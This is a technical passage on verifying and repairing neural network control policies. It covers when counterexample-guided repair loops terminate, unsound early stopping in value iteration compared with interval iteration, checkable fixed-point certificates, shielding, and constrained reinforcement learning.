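A neural network's parameters are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, examine whether the loop still ends. They describe the repair of a model with parameters θ as the problem

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every input x in X,

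where J measures the loss of performance and g is negative if the model violates the requirement on input x. For a policy in a deterministic environment, x could be the initial state and g the safety value of the run. The learner solves this problem with only the constraints for the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier then searches for another violation.

If the loop ends, its result is optimal. The final θ minimises J under some of the constraints and also satisfies all the others, so adding them could not have led to a better solution. Whether the loop ends depends on the model, the inputs and the verifier:

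| Model | Inputs | Counterexample returned | Is the loop certain to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded polytope | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst violation | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Left open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any, even linear | Bounded | Any violation | No |

The first two results also assume that the requirement is linear. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst violation is always at a corner. A polytope has finitely many corners, and each needs to appear as a counterexample at most once. For a single neuron, the worst violation can also be at a corner of the box.

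Linear models don't need the loop, because the learner can impose the constraints at all corners of the input box from the start. Boetius and colleagues tested this direct method on linear models that predict where a database stores a record. With the stricter of two error limits, it succeeded for 72% of the models, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods. But a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so the direct method suits models with few inputs.

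With unbounded inputs, the loop can move further and further from the solution. In one example, θ is a single number, x can be any real number, and

J(θ) = max(0, −θ),
g(θ, x) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1.

The solution is θ = −1, which satisfies the constraint for every x. But J is lower for θ ≥ 0, so the learner may start at θ = 0. The verifier returns x = 0, the learner moves to θ = 1, the verifier returns x = 1, the learner moves to θ = 2, and so on forever.

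The last row of the table concerns verifiers that stop at the first violation they find. Suppose θ has to be at least x for every x between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the smallest θ that satisfies every counterexample so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the learner sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. A verifier that returns any violation might instead return 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. The learner raises θ to each of these values, but θ always stays below 1/2. Each counterexample rules out the candidate that produced it, but infinitely many candidates always remain.

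A safety margin solves this problem. If the learner keeps θ at least 0.1 above every stored x, each repair raises θ by more than 0.1, so ten repairs are always enough. The same idea works for networks if a single Lipschitz constant L holds for every network the learner may propose. A margin of m at a stored input then rules out violations within a distance of m/L, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many counterexamples that far apart. But the result may be more cautious than necessary, or there may be no network that achieves the margin.

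Boetius and colleagues' experiments showed no practical disadvantage in stopping the verifier at the first violation. Returning the worst violation often saved rounds, but finding it took longer. On the larger networks, which classified images or controlled aircraft, the verifier that stopped early usually led to a faster repair. On the image classifier, a falsifier found counterexamples about ten times as fast as this verifier. The loop could therefore run the falsifier until it found no more counterexamples and then switch to the verifier, which still had to approve the final network. But the requirements in these experiments concerned single outputs of a network. For policies that act repeatedly, Boetius and Leue give no general guarantee that the loop ends.

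### Kinds of counterexample and memory

Jha and Seshia study whether a learner can find the right program when there are infinitely many candidates. They represent a program as a set of natural numbers, each of which could stand for one possible run. The learner receives the members of the right set one by one, and a counterexample whenever its current guess contains a number outside that set. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes right and then never changes.

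In this setting, the smallest counterexample is no more useful than an arbitrary one. A learner that receives 57 as a counterexample can test the smaller members of its guess one at a time and find the smallest wrong number itself. This is consistent with the result that the worst violation helps with repair, because only finitely many natural numbers are smaller than 57, whereas infinitely many inputs may lie between a violation and the worst one. The repair loop also makes no extra queries to look for a worse violation.

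Limiting the size of counterexamples reduces what the learner can find. Suppose the right set contains either all numbers or only those up to some limit. A learner can first guess "all numbers". If it receives a counterexample, it knows that there is a limit, and then guesses that the limit is the largest member it has seen so far. But if the checker reports only counterexamples below 200 and the limit is 500, the learner never learns that its first guess was wrong. (The paper uses slightly different sets, which a learner could identify from their members alone.) Similarly, a checker that examines only the first 200 steps of each run never reports a failure at step 201.

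A checker may also report only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, much as engineers look for bugs by making small changes to a run that worked. This restriction is another disadvantage for a learner with unlimited memory, but Jha and Seshia argue that it can sometimes help a learner with limited memory. Because the checker's responses then depend on earlier examples, the learner can use test guesses to recover information it has not stored.

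### When the checker stops too early

Model checkers are large programs and can give wrong results. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in external software. An unsound algorithm was in common use for years.

A checker can solve the equations of a small Markov chain directly. For larger models, it often uses value iteration, which starts with a failure probability of 0 for every state that is not bad. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average of the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), variants of this algorithm are the default in PRISM and Storm. The values rise towards the true probabilities.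 Value iteration traditionally stops when they hardly change from one step to the next, although this may only mean that they are converging slowly.

For example, a robot on standby might crash with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, reach its dock with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stay where it is. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. The first step of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the checker stops and reports a crash probability of 10⁻⁷. If the same tolerance applies to the relative change instead, the checker continues for about 900,000 steps and reports 0.083. With a limit of 0.1, the robot passes in both cases, although its true crash probability is 0.5.

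Stopping value iteration early always makes the failure probability too low, so a safety check can pass an unsafe policy. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that PRISM reported such results as definitive, although on most case studies up to then the error had stayed within the tolerance.

Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second calculation that starts from 1. The true probability always lies between the two values. For the policy that always picks Slow, both calculations use the update 0.01 + 0.39x:

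| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.4000 |
| 2 | 0.0139 | 0.1660 |
| 3 | 0.0154 | 0.0747 |
| 4 | 0.0160 | 0.0391 |
| 5 | 0.0162 | 0.0253 |
| 6 | 0.0163 | 0.0199 |

After six steps, the upper bound is below 0.02 and the policy passes. For the robot on standby, the upper bound is still 0.9999999 after the first step, so the checker continues. After about 1.1 million steps, the lower bound exceeds 0.1, which refutes the policy.

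The upper bound may get stuck if the system can stay in a group of harmless states forever. For example, if a state leads only to itself, its update is x = x, and a starting value of 1 never falls. So the checker has to find such groups and simplify the model before it starts.

Rounding can still make a bound wrong. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents an implementation that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The researchers proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, from the theory of MDPs down to the low-level code, and built it into the model checker mcsta. The implementation is about as fast as other leading tools. The proof covers only this algorithm within mcsta, whose developers are replacing unverified parts one at a time.

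Some errors had gone undetected despite proofs on paper. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another algorithm with reliable bounds, but Kohlen and colleagues report an omission in its published pseudocode that affected one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that an earlier implementation of interval iteration in mcsta never finished on some inputs when calculating expected rewards.

### Certificates that another program can check

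Instead of proving that the whole checker is correct, one can have it produce a certificate for each result. For an upper bound on the failure probability, Chatterjee and colleagues use a number x(s) between 0 and 1 for every state s, with x(s) = 1 for bad states. In a Markov chain, the certificate is valid if every other state satisfies

Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) ≤ x(s).

The true failure probabilities are the smallest numbers that satisfy these conditions, so no valid certificate can be lower than them. For the Slow policy, x(Narrow) = 0.0165 is valid because 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.0165 = 0.016435, which is less than 0.0165. This calculation proves that the policy meets the limit of 0.02. For the robot on standby, a reported crash probability of 0.083 would fail the test because the left side of the condition is slightly larger than 0.083.

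Reversing the inequality is not enough to prove a lower bound on the failure probability. A harmless state that leads only to itself would satisfy the reversed inequality with x = 1, although its failure probability is 0. The certificate therefore also contains a distance for each state, which proves that a bad state is reachable from every state where x is positive. The Farkas certificates described earlier do not need these distances because they rely on the assumption that every run eventually ends. A safe verdict needs only the upper bound, which is simpler.

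Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates for MDPs to Storm and produced a separate checker that they verified in Isabelle/HOL. The checker uses exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors. Ordinary rounding in Storm often makes a certificate invalid, but rounding in the safe direction produces many more valid ones. The certificates also helped them find bugs while extending Storm. A counterexample-guided loop needs a certificate only for the candidate it returns, because a mistaken refutation cannot make the result unsafe. The certificate covers only the MDP that Storm built, so checking it could miss an error in translating the model file into that MDP.

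### Four kinds of guarantee

What a passed check means depends on the kind of requirement and the kind of checker:

| Guarantee | Example | What it establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded horizon, all starts | VESPA's mountain car | The car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every initial state | The dynamics are known and deterministic |
| Probability threshold | CPLUS, supermartingale certificates | The failure probability is below a limit, often with no time limit | The transition probabilities or the distribution of the noise are correct |
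| Worst case over a set | rfPG, Robust Lexpop | A minimum value holds in every listed environment | The real environment is on the list and does not change during a run |
| Statistical confidence | Battery charging | With a stated confidence, at most a small share of new runs fail | New runs come from the same distribution as the test runs |

The term "probabilistic guarantee" can refer to either the second or the last row. With a probability threshold, the policy may fail, but the bound on how often it fails is certain if the model is correct. With statistical confidence, the bound itself may be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. The survey by Marzari and colleagues separates formal from probabilistic guarantees. It lists a 2021 method by Carr and colleagues as probabilistic, even though that method's model checker calculates the probability from the model. If the transition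 probabilities come from samples, both kinds of uncertainty apply.

### Shielding

A shield is a program that checks each action at run time and replaces any that are too dangerous. It uses a safety model to work out in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. The policy can then be an unverified neural network and can keep learning after deployment. By contrast, a policy that has passed a check must be checked again after every change.

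Like a model checker, a shield needs a correct safety model. It also needs the current state or, with partial observation, has to track all the states the system might be in. Marzari and colleagues report that shielding can guarantee safety at run time but has been tested mainly on small problems with discrete states. In continuous spaces, a certificate such as a barrier function can provide this guarantee. But if the certificate is a trained network, someone has to verify that network instead of the policy.

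Shields work best when no risk is acceptable. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. A limit on total risk is harder to enforce because the shield checks one action at a time. Suppose a shield for the narrow passage permits an action only if the robot can still keep its crash probability below 0.02 from that point. It would always block Fast, although picking Slow four times and then Fast has a total crash probability of only 0.0183. In other tasks, such a shield may be too permissive. A robot that takes a 1% risk 100 times stays within the limit at every step but crashes with probability 0.63. To enforce threshold safety, the shield would also have to track the risk already taken. A model checker avoids both errors because it calculates the total risk over whole runs.

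### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost to the usual reward and looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. A common approach is to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and to raise λ whenever the estimated cost exceeds d. The designer can then set a limit directly and does not have to guess how large a penalty should be. The method needs only a simulator or a real system to practise on, so it can handle large networks and complex environments that no model checker can analyse.

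The limit applies to an average, and policies that behave very differently can have the same average. With a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and no discounting, a policy that is unsafe for one step in 10% of its runs has the same expected cost, 0.1, as one that is unsafe for 100 steps in 0.1% of its runs. The expected cost equals the failure probability if each run ends at its first failure and costs are not discounted. Under these conditions, the constraint with d = 1 − α corresponds to threshold safety, except when the failure probability is exactly 1 − α.

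Even then, the learner only estimates the cost from samples, so the trained policy may exceed the limit. If a rare failure never occurs in training, it adds nothing to the estimate and λ does not rise. In Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's experiments, a fixed penalty during ordinary training did not reduce the number of failures in any of the four tasks.

Constrained learning can also be the first half of a counterexample-guided loop, since a policy trained to keep its cost low is more likely to pass the check. The repair method of Boetius and Leue is an example, although its constraint requires every run to be safe instead of limiting the average cost.
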